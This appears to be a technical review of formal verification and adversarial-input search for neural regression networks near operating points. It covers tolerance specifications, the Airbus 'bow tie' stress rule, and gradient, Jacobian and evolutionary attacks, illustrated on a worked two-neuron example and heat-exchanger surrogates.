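# Formal verification for finding adversarial inputs to neural regression models near operating points

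## Regression networks, operating points and the verification question

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more numbers, such as a temperature, a mechanical stress or a quantity of fuel. A classifier outputs a label, such as "frog" or "stop sign". Engineers use regression networks in place of instruments and slow calculations, and usually judge them by their average error on test data. A low average can hide large errors at particular inputs, including inputs very close to ones the network handles well. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether a system meets a stated requirement. For a regression network, the requirement is typically that the output stays within some limit for every input in a given region. An input in that region that breaks the requirement is called an adversarial input, or counterexample.

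*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network, built for an engine controller, that estimates how much fuel an engine injected during a short interval. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. On one test example, the estimate was off by 4%. The researchers then searched for the most damaging change to the readings that stayed within the noise they had observed in the sensors, which they put at 1% for each reading in the series and 0.1% for the single reading. That change raised the error on the same example to 15%.

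The worst case matters even if nobody is attacking the engine. Wong and colleagues concede that a fuel sensor may never encounter the worst possible noise in service, but they still want to bound the error it would cause, because the bound can serve as a specification of the sensor's accuracy under all noise of the stated size.

### From inputs to a number

A feed-forward network passes numbers one way, from the inputs through one or more layers of hidden neurons to the output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off"). In a regression network, the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. Training adjusts the weights until the error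 over a set of recorded examples is small.

The fuel network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, since an engine controller has little room for more. Two inputs and two neurons are enough to show every step by hand:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.9)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2 + 0.1)

y = 1 + 3 h1 − 2 h2

At x1 = x2 = 0.5, each hidden neuron outputs 0.1, so y = 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.

Engineers use networks of this kind mainly as virtual sensors and surrogates. A virtual sensor, such as the fuel network, estimates a quantity from the readings of other instruments. Engineers train a surrogate on the results of a slow simulation or calculation, then run it in place of the original. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogates for heat and fluid flow in nuclear plants. It describes run times falling from several hours to milliseconds,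 with typical errors below 1–2%.

Whatever the network's job, the system around it spends most of its time near a few familiar conditions. An operating point is the combination of input values that describes one of these conditions, such as a particular load, speed and temperature. The operating range is the whole set of input values the network is designed to handle. An engineer can draw a perturbation box around an operating point by giving each input its own interval, wide enough to cover sensor noise or small changes in conditions. If the operating point for the two-neuron network is (0.5, 0.5) and each input can move by 0.1 either way, the box is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

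Choosing the size of the box requires judgement about the system. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of verification methods, warn that verifying a very small region reveals little about a network's real robustness. In a very large region, the altered input may differ so much from the original that a different output is correct.

### One question in two forms

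Suppose that y must not fall below 0.65 anywhere in the square. The decision form of the verification question is whether some input in the box gives y < 0.65. The optimisation form asks for the lowest value y reaches in the box. More generally, with f for the network, x₀ for the operating point and B for the box, the optimisation form asks for a worst-case deviation such as

max |f(x) − f(x₀)| over all x in B,

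and the decision form asks whether that number exceeds the tolerance, the largest deviation or error that the specification permits. (A tolerance can also be a fixed limit on the output, as in the example, or a limit on the gap to the correct value.)

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, set out both forms in one framework. They add that one can either fix the box and look for the largest change in output, or fix an unacceptable change in output and look for the smallest disturbance that produces it.

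Solving the optimisation problem exactly settles the decision problem for every tolerance. A program that only answers yes or no can still narrow down the worst case if users run it repeatedly with different limits. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay in a safe region that extended 0.35 m to either side of the centre. The estimated error on unseen inputs was 0.024 m, which they considered very satisfactory. Yet their program found joint angles for which the prediction left the safe region, and others for which it passed limits of 0.45 m and 0.55 m. At 0.575 m the program proved that no allowed input could exceed the limit. The most extreme prediction was therefore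 at least 0.2 m outside the safe region, about eight times the estimated error. The study covered the arm's whole input domain, not the surroundings of one operating point, but the mismatch between average error and worst case is the same.

### What the corners show

The obvious first test of the two-neuron network is to try the extremes, where both inputs sit at the ends of their intervals.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
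|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

All four corners pass, the lowest with 0.7, and so does the operating point with 1.1. These five tests don't establish whether y stays at or above 0.65 across the whole square. The corner results would prove that it does if y were linear, because a linear function on a box always takes its lowest value at a corner. But the ReLUs make y nonlinear here. The first neuron is off at (0.4, 0.4) and the second is off at (0.4, 0.6), while both are on at the other two corners. The surface of y therefore has creases inside the square, and a low point can lie on a crease away from every corner.

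Adding more tests still leaves gaps, since the square holds infinitely many points. Images are a partial exception because each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. This let Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) justify searching a finite grid in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, an early work on verifying image classifiers, though they call a search in single steps impractical. Temperatures and pressures have no such natural steps, and brute force soon becomes infeasible anyway as the number of inputs grows. The heat-exchanger surrogates that Roy and colleagues study take 102 inputs, so a box around one of their operating points has 2^102 corners, about 5 × 10^30.

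Random sampling avoids the count but gives a weaker guarantee. If the bad inputs fill a fraction p of the box, n independent random tests miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For a fraction of one in a million and ten thousand tests, that probability is 99%. Sampling can support a claim about proportions, such as the "95/95" statement nuclear engineers often use, which means 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases meet the criterion. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) makes the point that, for manufacturing tolerances in computing hardware, such a statement leaves the error of the worst acceptable device unknown. Likewise, knowing a percentile of the error in a perturbation box leaves the maximum error unknown.

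A finite number of tests amounts to a proof only if there is a guaranteed limit on how much the network's output can change between the tested inputs. For the two-neuron network, a rough limit is easy to find. Whichever neurons are on, a change in x1 changes y by at most 3 times as much, and a change in x2 changes it by at most 5 times as much. Within the box, x1 and x2 each stay within 0.1 of their values at the operating point, so y can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, from 1.1 to 0.3.

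### The possible answers

This calculation would prove a requirement that y stay above 0.25. For the actual requirement of 0.65, the result is "unknown", because 0.3 is only a lower bound and the network may never output anything that low.

Verification programs, or verifiers, return the same kinds of answer, and most search for a counterexample. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the claim "every input in the region satisfies the property" is false exactly when some input in the region violates it, so the verifier searches for such an input. If it shows that none exists, it reports "unsat", for unsatisfiable, and the property is proved. If it finds one, it reports "sat" and returns the input. Otherwise, it reports "unknown" or runs out of time, and the question remains open.

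A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. The slope calculation above is sound but not complete, because it can end in "unknown" no matter how much time it is given.

Soundness is the property engineers most need to keep, and a verifier can be both sound and fast. Completeness takes much more computation. Each ReLU can be on or off, so two neurons give up to four cases and the 32 neurons of the fuel network give up to about 4.3 billion, although many of the neurons never switch in a small box. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier with a deadline can therefore still finish without an answer. A timeout is not even weak evidence of safety, because it may only mean that the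 problem was hard.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the input through the network and check the output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two tools disagreed in the field's annual competition, the one that claimed a violation had to supply an input, which the organisers then ran through the network. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. One wrong answer therefore cancelled fifteen correct ones, so returning no verdict was better than returning a doubtful one.

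A correct proof covers only the stated property over the stated inputs. A proof that y stays at or above 0.65 in the square would not extend to an input of 0.61, and it would not show that 1.1 is the right output at the operating point.

### Why classifiers came first

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field back to Pulina and Tacchella's work on the robot arm, so one of the earliest networks to be formally verified was a regression network. The surge of interest came a few years later, from work on image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel an image. Huang and colleagues give the example of photographs of cars that, after small alterations, a network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. Many attacks and defences followed, and then work on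 verification. Most of the 39 works in Meng and colleagues' survey treat the network as a classifier, as does the survey itself.

This is partly because the requirement for a classifier is easy to state: the label should not change under a small disturbance. The output of a useful regression network, however, has to change a little when its inputs do. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) called attacks on regression networks "a critical yet understudied problem". They saw no obvious way to carry over the provable defences developed for classifiers, because those relied on the prediction staying exactly the same. Two years later, however, Wong and colleagues adapted one of these defences to the fuel sensor. They computed guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output and trained the network on whichever limit lay further from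 the correct value.

Many verifiers still accepted only classifiers when Mohr, Drainas and Geist (2021) wanted to know how far a small disturbance could move a predicted river temperature, so they had to modify one for *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction*. For a German stream called the Abens, the largest of their three networks had the lowest typical test error, 0.50 °C against 0.63 °C for the smallest. But its average output shift under disturbance was 1.7, against 0.78 for the smallest. Choosing by test error alone would therefore have meant picking the network with the weakest guarantee, although some of the difference in shift may be an artefact, since the tool computes outer limits that can be looser for larger networks.

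Regression has since gained a modest place in the field. Roy and colleagues still describe research on attacks as almost exclusively about classification, but the 2026 competition included networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, look up positions in a database index, and predict settings for a power grid when demand varies around a known load profile. For each of these networks, someone first had to decide how large an error counts as a failure. In classification, the boundary between labels already sets that threshold, but in regression "there is no natural margin", as *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts it.

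## What makes an input adversarial when the output is a number

A regression network's output should change when its inputs do, so a specification has to state how much change is too much. It also has to state which value the perturbed output is compared with, and that choice can change whether a model passes.

### Drift, nominal truth and true error

Let f be the network, g the correct answer, x the operating point and d the perturbation. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, distinguishes three quantities that an attack can try to maximise. (A neural operator is a network that takes in a whole function, such as an initial flow field, and returns another, in place of a numerical solver.)

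- Drift, |f(x + d) − f(x)|, is the distance from the network's own output at the operating point.
- Error against the nominal truth, |f(x + d) − g(x)|, is the distance from the correct answer at the operating point.
- True error, |f(x + d) − g(x + d)|, is the distance from the correct answer at the perturbed input.

Suppose the correct law is g(x) = 10x, the operating point is x = 1, the box runs from 0.95 to 1.05 (5% either way), and the tolerance is 0.3. The table gives the worst case within the box for four possible models.

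| Model | Drift | Error against nominal truth | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| f = 10.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| f = 10x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = 5 + 5x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constant model f = 10 ignores its input, so it gets a perfect drift score, but it is wrong by 0.5 at both ends of the box. The exact model fails the drift test even though it is right everywhere. Raising the constant to 10.4 makes the model worse without changing its drift, because drift does not depend on the correct answer. The model in the last row has half the correct slope and rightly passes on all three measures, since its error never exceeds the tolerance.

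Sun makes the general point that a perfect surrogate has zero true error but may have large drift, because the correct solution changes with the input. Nguyen and Raff had noticed in 2018 that, conversely, a network with a constant output is useless even though it is immune to attack by the drift measure. They proposed training networks with a penalty on drift and relied on the ordinary training error to keep the output from becoming constant.

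Drift does still say something about true error. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x + d) − g(x + d)| ≤ |f(x + d) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x + d) − g(x)|.

The true error is at most the sum of the drift, the error at the operating point, and the distance the correct answer moves. An engineer who has limits on the last two can use a proof of low drift to limit the true error. For the constant model f = 10, the three terms are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the true error reaches their sum, 0.5.

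The same ambiguity exists for classifiers, but it matters less there. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the classification literature by whether they compare the classifier's label for the altered input with its label for the original input, the correct label for the original input or the correct label for the altered input. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the correct label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Both assumptions are reasonable for a slightly altered photograph of a car. In regression the second usually fails, because the correct output varies with the input.

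### Noise in the reading or a change in the system

The right reference value for measuring error depends on what the perturbation represents. Noise in a fuel sensor changes the reading but not the amount of fuel injected, so Wong and colleagues were right to measure error against the quantity recorded for the undisturbed example. If the actual load on a wing rises by 5%, the stress changes too, and only the true error shows whether a surrogate predicts the new stress accurately.

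Fog on a road is closer to the noise case, because a driver would steer the same way with or without it. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted angle by at least a chosen amount. This change is a fair measure of error here, provided the network steered correctly in clear weather. Their artificial fog shifted the predictions by nearly 1 radian on average, or almost 60 degrees.

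Researchers often hold the true value fixed simply because they cannot compute a new one. Nguyen and Raff tested their defence on tables of recorded data, including house prices and crime figures, with an attack that pushed the prediction away from the recorded value. They conceded in a footnote that the perturbation might also change the true value, but they could not calculate the change because they did not know the function that had generated the data. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) uses the same convention in statistical theory, where the attacker sees the true output and then alters only the input.

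The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), distinguishes stability from sensitivity. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. The standard's notes associate stability with input changes that are noise, and sensitivity with changes that carry information. The 2022 draft stated more explicitly that a stability test requires prior knowledge of the expected output and suits regions where the right answer is known to stay similar. It advised against using the test on chaotic systems, except to compare one network with another.

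Treating the perturbation as noise also changes what the exact model's failure means. If the true state is 1 and the sensor reads 1.05, the model f = 10x returns 10.5 when the right answer is 10. This is a real error, but a better model cannot remove it everywhere. With 5% noise, a reading of 1.05 could come from a true state of 1 or of 1.1, for which the right answers are 10 and 11. Any single number a model returns for that reading is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. No model can therefore meet a tolerance of 0.3 at both operating points with this sensor alone, so the engineer has to buy a better sensor, add another input or relax the requirement. Diochnos and colleagues point to a similar result for classifiers, that accuracy and robustness can provably conflict when the reference is the original correct label.

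### Absolute, relative and mixed tolerances

An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as 2 °C. It suits cases where the harm depends only on the size of the error. A relative tolerance is a percentage of a reference value, and suits quantities that range over several orders of magnitude.

A relative tolerance requires a choice of reference value. Barker (2015) compares the options in *PEP 485*, the proposal behind Python's standard test for approximate equality. The numbers 10 and 9 differ by 1, which is 10% of the larger number but more than 10% of the smaller. If one of the values is known to be right, Barker considers it appropriate to scale by that one. In verification, scaling by a value at the operating point is practical because that value is a single number known before the search starts, which keeps the limit constant throughout the box.

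Relative tolerances fail near zero. If the nominal output is 0, any change exceeds every percentage tolerance because, as Barker puts it, "no value is small relative to zero". Small nonzero outputs are also a problem. Wong and colleagues normalised their fuel quantities to run from 0 to 1 and used an exact solver to find the worst relative error for each test example. For a conventionally trained network, this error averaged 15% for quantities in the top fifth of the range and 125% for those in the bottom fifth. Taking the middle of each band as typical, those percentages correspond to similar absolute errors, roughly 0.14 and 0.13. The percentage was much higher in the bottom fifth because the denominator was smaller.

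A mixed tolerance avoids this by setting a floor. One version allows whichever is larger, a fixed amount A or a percentage p of the nominal value:

limit = max(A, p × |nominal value|).

Another version adds the two tolerances, which Barker considers harder to understand. With A = 1, p = 5% and a nominal value of 20, taking the larger allows a deviation of 1 and adding them allows 2. Choosing the floor A requires knowledge of the application. Barker left it at zero by default, arguing that any other default would let some users' tests pass when they should fail.

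Limits can also differ by direction. If the two-neuron network's output must stay at or above 0.65, it can fall by up to 0.45 from the nominal 1.1 but rise by any amount. A symmetric tolerance of 0.45 would be violated at the corner (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 1.7. One-sided limits make sense when underestimating a stress is dangerous but overestimating it only leads to an earlier inspection.

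When there is no reliable figure for how much the output should change, one option is to estimate it from data. Nguyen and Raff found each training example's nearest neighbour and did not penalize output changes up to the difference between the two recorded outputs. This allows a larger tolerance where the true function is steep. The estimate can mislead, however, because the nearest neighbour may lie in a direction along which the output barely changes.

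### The Airbus "bow tie"

A rule from aircraft maintenance shows how these choices work together. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tested surrogates at Airbus that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Their rule limits drift. Each load may move by up to 5% of its own value, so the perturbed input x′ satisfies

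x − 0.05|x| ≤ x′ ≤ x + 0.05|x|, separately for each load.

For every such x′ and every output i from 1 to 81, the rule then requires

- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,
- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 |fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

The stresses are normalised, so 10 and 1 are not in physical units. On a graph of permitted deviation against nominal output, the constant band in the middle looks like a knot and the widening bands on either side look like wings, hence the name. The constants reflect safety requirements from Airbus's structural experts. The researchers deliberately set the input and output percentages equal.

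Under this rule, the permitted deviation is 1 at a nominal output of 10, drops to 0.5 just above 10, and does not return to 1 until the nominal output reaches 20. A shift of 0.6 is therefore acceptable for a stress of 9.9 but a violation for a stress of 10.1. Using the larger of 1 and 5% of the nominal output would have removed this jump but loosened the limits between 10 and 20.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a 5% change in the loads should change a stress by no more than 5%. The following argument concerns the specification and is not a finding of the Airbus study. If a structure's stress is exactly y = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the stress at (1, 1) is 1. Raising x₁ by 5% and lowering x₂ by 5% changes it to 3.15 − 1.90 = 1.25, an increase of 25%. This change is within the bow tie because an output of 1 falls in the knot. At (20, 20), however, the same percentage changes raise the stress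 from 20 to 25, an increase five times the permitted deviation. A surrogate that matched the true stress at (20, 20) and satisfied the specification could return at most 21 at the perturbed loads, so it would be wrong by at least 4.

For any law of the form y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, the largest relative change under a perturbation of p per cent is

p × (|a₁x₁| + |a₂x₂| + …) / |a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …|.

The fraction equals 1 only if all the terms have the same sign, and it grows without limit as they approach cancellation. Stress in an elastic structure is often close to a weighted sum of the loads, and loads can oppose one another, so such cancellation is quite plausible. It is unclear how many of the Airbus violations it explains. Ducoffe and colleagues found counterexamples mostly at outputs above 10 and concluded that looser limits deserved study. Both are consistent with a rule that is too strict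 at those outputs, but a poor surrogate could equally explain why the failures concentrate there.

### Choosing the box

The input box needs as much justification as the output tolerance. Measured noise is the most defensible basis, and Wong and colleagues used it to set their figures of 1% and 0.1%. They normalised all inputs to between 0 and 1, so these appear to be percentages of the full range, not of each reading. They also clipped the perturbed values to that range. Without clipping, a reading of 0.995 could become 1.005, and the search might return a counterexample outside the range the network was built to accept.

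A perturbation limit set as a percentage of each input's value is easy to specify, but it depends on where the scale has its zero. Five per cent of 20 °C is 1 degree, while 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is almost 15. An input that is exactly zero at the operating point cannot change at all, so verification never covers what happens if an absent load appears. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) instead measures the perturbation relative to the size of the whole input vector. That definition lets a zero input change, but it may also let a small input change by many times its own value.

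A box lets each input vary independently, whichever scale it uses, so it includes combinations of values that physics rules out. All 216 loads in the Airbus test can vary separately, although a single gust or manoeuvre would change many of them together. In the fuel sensor's time series, one reading can be 1% too high and the next 1% too low. Random electrical noise might cause that, but a calibration error would push all the readings the same way.

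The two-neuron network shows how much this can matter. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two thermometers in the same pipe that always agree. Only the diagonal of the square can then occur, and on it

y = 0.8 + 3 max(0, 2x₁ − 0.9),

which never falls below 0.8. The output of 0.7 at the corner (0.6, 0.4) belongs to a situation that cannot arise.

Engineers can add constraints to the box, for example that x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.05. They can also perturb a few underlying causes, such as the strength of a gust, and compute the inputs from those. Both methods narrow the guarantee. If one thermometer fails, the readings may no longer agree, and a proof that assumed agreement does not cover that case. Using the plain box is more cautious because a proof for the whole box also covers every correlated subset inside it, but some of the counterexamples it produces may be unrealistic.

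### Requirements on many outputs

A network with several outputs needs a rule for combining their pass-or-fail results. In the Airbus test, an operating point fails if there is a violation in any of the 81 stresses. This is a sensible safety requirement, but a high failure rate per operating point does not show that most outputs are unreliable. If each output passed at 99% of operating points, independently of the others, all 81 would pass together at only 44% of them. Stresses in one structure are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

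Sun's attacks use an overall norm instead, based by default on the sum of the squared errors across the output. An overall norm suits a flow field with thousands of values, but it can be small even when one local error is large. With 81 outputs, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could mean that every output is off by 0.1, or that one is off by 0.9 and the rest are exact. The average is the wrong measure if that one output is the stress that decides when a part needs replacing.

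Setting separate limits for each output avoids the problem and shows where a model is weak. Ducoffe and colleagues used the same constants for all 81 stresses, though their software accepts others. They found some outputs much easier to attack than others, and suggested reconsidering whether the persistently vulnerable ones belong in the model.

### Counterexamples that are correct behaviour

A verifier can only check the specification it receives, so even a sound one may return a counterexample in which the network has made no mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with image classifiers. For example, an altered handwritten 0 may also look like a 6, which makes 6 an acceptable answer. Using a panel of other networks in place of a human expert, they judged 6.9% of the counterexamples for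 handwritten digits to be false alarms, and just under 2% of those for small colour photographs. Manual checks of a subset gave higher rates. For one digit network, they counted 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples, which is about 11%, although the paper reports 12.86%.

These rates do not apply to regression, where the correct answer changes continuously and a tight drift limit can make every counterexample a false alarm, as it did for f = 10x. An engineer can easily check a surrogate's counterexample by running the original simulation once at that input and comparing the outputs. Checking a virtual sensor is harder because there may be no simulation to run, in which case the engineer has to decide whether the altered readings represent noise around a known state or a different state.

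Widening the tolerance by the distance the correct answer can move would also stop the exact model from failing. In the example, the drift limit would rise from 0.3 to 0.8. But f = 26 − 16x, which slopes steeply in the wrong direction, would then pass too, even though its true error at x = 1.05 is 1.3. Checking counterexamples against the simulation rejects that model but misses the error in the constant model f = 10, because a drift search on it returns no counterexample to check. To catch that error, the search itself has to compare the model's output with the correct answer at the perturbed input.

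## Searching with gradients, evolution and random samples

A single counterexample proves that a network violates its tolerance. Bouchet and Vidal (2025) write in *Optimization by Directional Attacks* that verifying a network usually takes orders of magnitude more computation than attacking it. Many verifiers therefore search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs and that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first runs a gradient search called PGD.

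### Random samples

Random sampling requires only the ability to run the network. In the two-neuron network, y falls below 0.65 inside a thin triangle on the lower edge of the square, with corners at (0.475, 0.4), (0.55, 0.4) and (0.4875, 0.4125). The triangle has a base of 0.075 and a height of 0.0125, so it covers about 1.2% of the square. The probability that 100 independent uniform samples all miss it is

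(1 − 0.0117)^100 ≈ 31%.

Bringing that probability below 1% takes 391 samples.

This is practical with two inputs, but the bad region can shrink quickly as inputs are added. Suppose a violation occurs only when ten particular inputs all lie in the top quarter of their intervals. The bad region then fills (1/4)^10 of the box, or about one part in a million.

### Following the gradient

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input at the point x. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies slopes during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it to move every input to one end of its interval in a single step. With r for the half-widths of the box, one per input, the rule for output i is

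x′ = x₀ + s · r · sign(∇fᵢ(x₀)),

where s = +1 looks for high outputs and s = −1 for low ones. If the network were linear throughout the box, this corner would be the exact worst case.

Attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient of the training loss instead. Nguyen and Raff applied this to regression by maximising the squared error (f(x) − t)², where t is the recorded value. Its gradient is 2(f(x) − t)∇f(x), so the direction of the attack depends on whether the prediction is already too high or too low. If the prediction starts slightly too high, a one-step attack pushes it higher and never tests how far it can fall. In a search for drift, t is the network's own output at the operating point, so the gradient there is zero and the attack does not move.

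Using the output itself as the search objective, and running one search to maximize it and another to minimize it, avoids both problems. Bouchet and Vidal use the term "directional attack" for a search that steers the output in a chosen direction. A surrogate with 81 outputs, like the one at Airbus, needs 162 such runs per operating point.

At (0.5, 0.5), both neurons of the small network are on and the gradient of y is (1, 5). The upward FGSM step goes to (0.6, 0.6), where y = 1.7, the highest value in the square. The downward step goes to (0.4, 0.4). Extrapolating from the gradient gives y = 0.5 there, but the first neuron switches off halfway along the path, and y stays at 0.8 from that point on. FGSM finds no violation in either direction.

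Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + s · α · sign(∇fᵢ(x(k))) ).

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any input outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. Nguyen and Raff used ten steps of 0.025 and a limit of 0.1, which fits the example square exactly. The first four downward steps are as follows.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Neurons on | y |
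|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | both | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | second only | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.425 | second only | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | second only | 0.6 |

At step 2 the search reaches the crease where the first neuron switches off. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero to be zero, so the gradient becomes (−2, 2) and the search moves along the crease to (0.5, 0.4), where y = 0.6 breaks the requirement. It then alternates between this point and (0.525, 0.4), where y = 0.625. A PGD program should therefore keep the best point of the whole run, not just the last one.

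PGD can also get stuck. Starting from the corner (0.4, 0.6), the same procedure goes straight down to (0.4, 0.5). Both neurons are off there, so the gradient is zero and, in exact arithmetic, the search stops at y = 1. Rounding error might keep the search going in this case, but a larger box would contain a whole area where both neurons are off. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points.

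### Attacks from the Jacobian

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, replace the repeated steps with a formula. They approximate the network near the operating point by

f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + J d,

where J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input. They then look for the perturbation d that makes J d largest. The answer depends on how the size of d is limited:

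- If each input may move by up to δ, the attack picks the output whose slopes have the largest total size and moves every input by δ in the direction that output favours. For a single output this is FGSM.
- If the ordinary (Euclidean) length of d may be at most δ, the attack moves along the direction that J stretches most. For a single output this is the direction of the gradient.
- If the changes may add up to at most δ, the attack spends all of it on one input.

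Under the linear approximation, d and −d change the output by the same amount in opposite directions, so Gupta and colleagues run the network on both and keep the one whose output is further from the recorded value. If a requirement has only a lower limit, the right choice is the one that lowers the output.

With δ = 0.1, both of the more restricted attacks succeed on the small network. The Euclidean version reaches about (0.480, 0.402), where y = 0.64. The single-input version lowers only x2 and reaches (0.5, 0.4), where y = 0.6. FGSM was allowed to move further than either, but it failed because it overshot the crease. This outcome is a coincidence of the example's geometry, but it is a good reason to try more than one kind of attack.

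Gupta and colleagues tested the Euclidean attack on four tabular datasets. The largest came from flight control, where a network refines a flight's estimated arrival time using its speed, distance, departure delay and other details. On about 740,000 test flights, the average error was 0.0092 in the paper's units. The attack's perturbations of length 0.1, measured on standardised inputs, raised the average error to 0.0209, while random perturbations of the same length raised it only to 0.0096.

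Random noise has so little effect because most of it points in directions that hardly change the output. For a linear function of n inputs, a random perturbation typically produces about 1/√n of the largest change possible for a perturbation of that length. Gupta and colleagues also tried refining their answers with a projected gradient search, but this improved them only marginally, apparently because the linear approximation was good enough for perturbations that small.

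### Differential evolution

Sometimes the search has no usable gradient. A supplier may deliver a compiled model that returns only outputs, or the gradient may be almost zero where the search starts. Differential evolution needs only the outputs. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and builds new ones from the differences between them.

Roy and colleagues used it to look for damaging changes to at most k inputs of a surrogate. Each candidate is a list of k pairs, and each pair names an input and gives it a new value. In every generation, the program does the following for each candidate c:

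1. It forms a trial candidate, v = c_best + F(c_a − c_b), from the best candidate so far and two others chosen at random, with F between 0.5 and 1.
2. It rounds the input numbers in v to whole numbers, clips the new values to the permitted range, and runs the network.
3. It replaces c with v if v changes the output more.

The steps are long while the candidates are scattered, and they get shorter as the candidates gather around a good solution. For k = 3, the population has 120 candidates and evolves for up to 150 generations, so one attack can run the network about 18,000 times. A typical attack took two minutes on a graphics processor.

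### Four surrogates of a heat exchanger

The surrogates predict the flow through a heat exchanger of a type considered for advanced reactors. Their 102 inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux through the wall at 100 positions. They return the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. Roy and colleagues trained four designs on the same simulations and attacked each design on all 310 test cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the search changed the output, measured over the whole field, by more than 30%.

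| Surrogate | Clean error | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 3 inputs, random | d_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 0.3 | 31.9 |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Clean error, the average error on unaltered test cases, does not reflect these differences. The random baseline tried 50 random changes per case within the same limits, and even with ten inputs it never succeeded in more than 8.7% of cases. The comparison favours differential evolution, which ran the network thousands of times per case, but the number of tries alone probably doesn't explain a gap between 1.0% and 94.5%.

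The last column is the effective perturbation dimension, which Roy and colleagues introduce to explain the pattern. Let sᵢ be the length of the Jacobian's i-th column, which measures how strongly input i affects the whole output. Then

d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²).

d_eff ranges from 1, when one input has all the influence, to d, when all d inputs have equal influence. For the two-neuron network at (0.5, 0.5), the column lengths are 1 and 5, so d_eff = 36/26, or about 1.4, and x2 has most of the influence.

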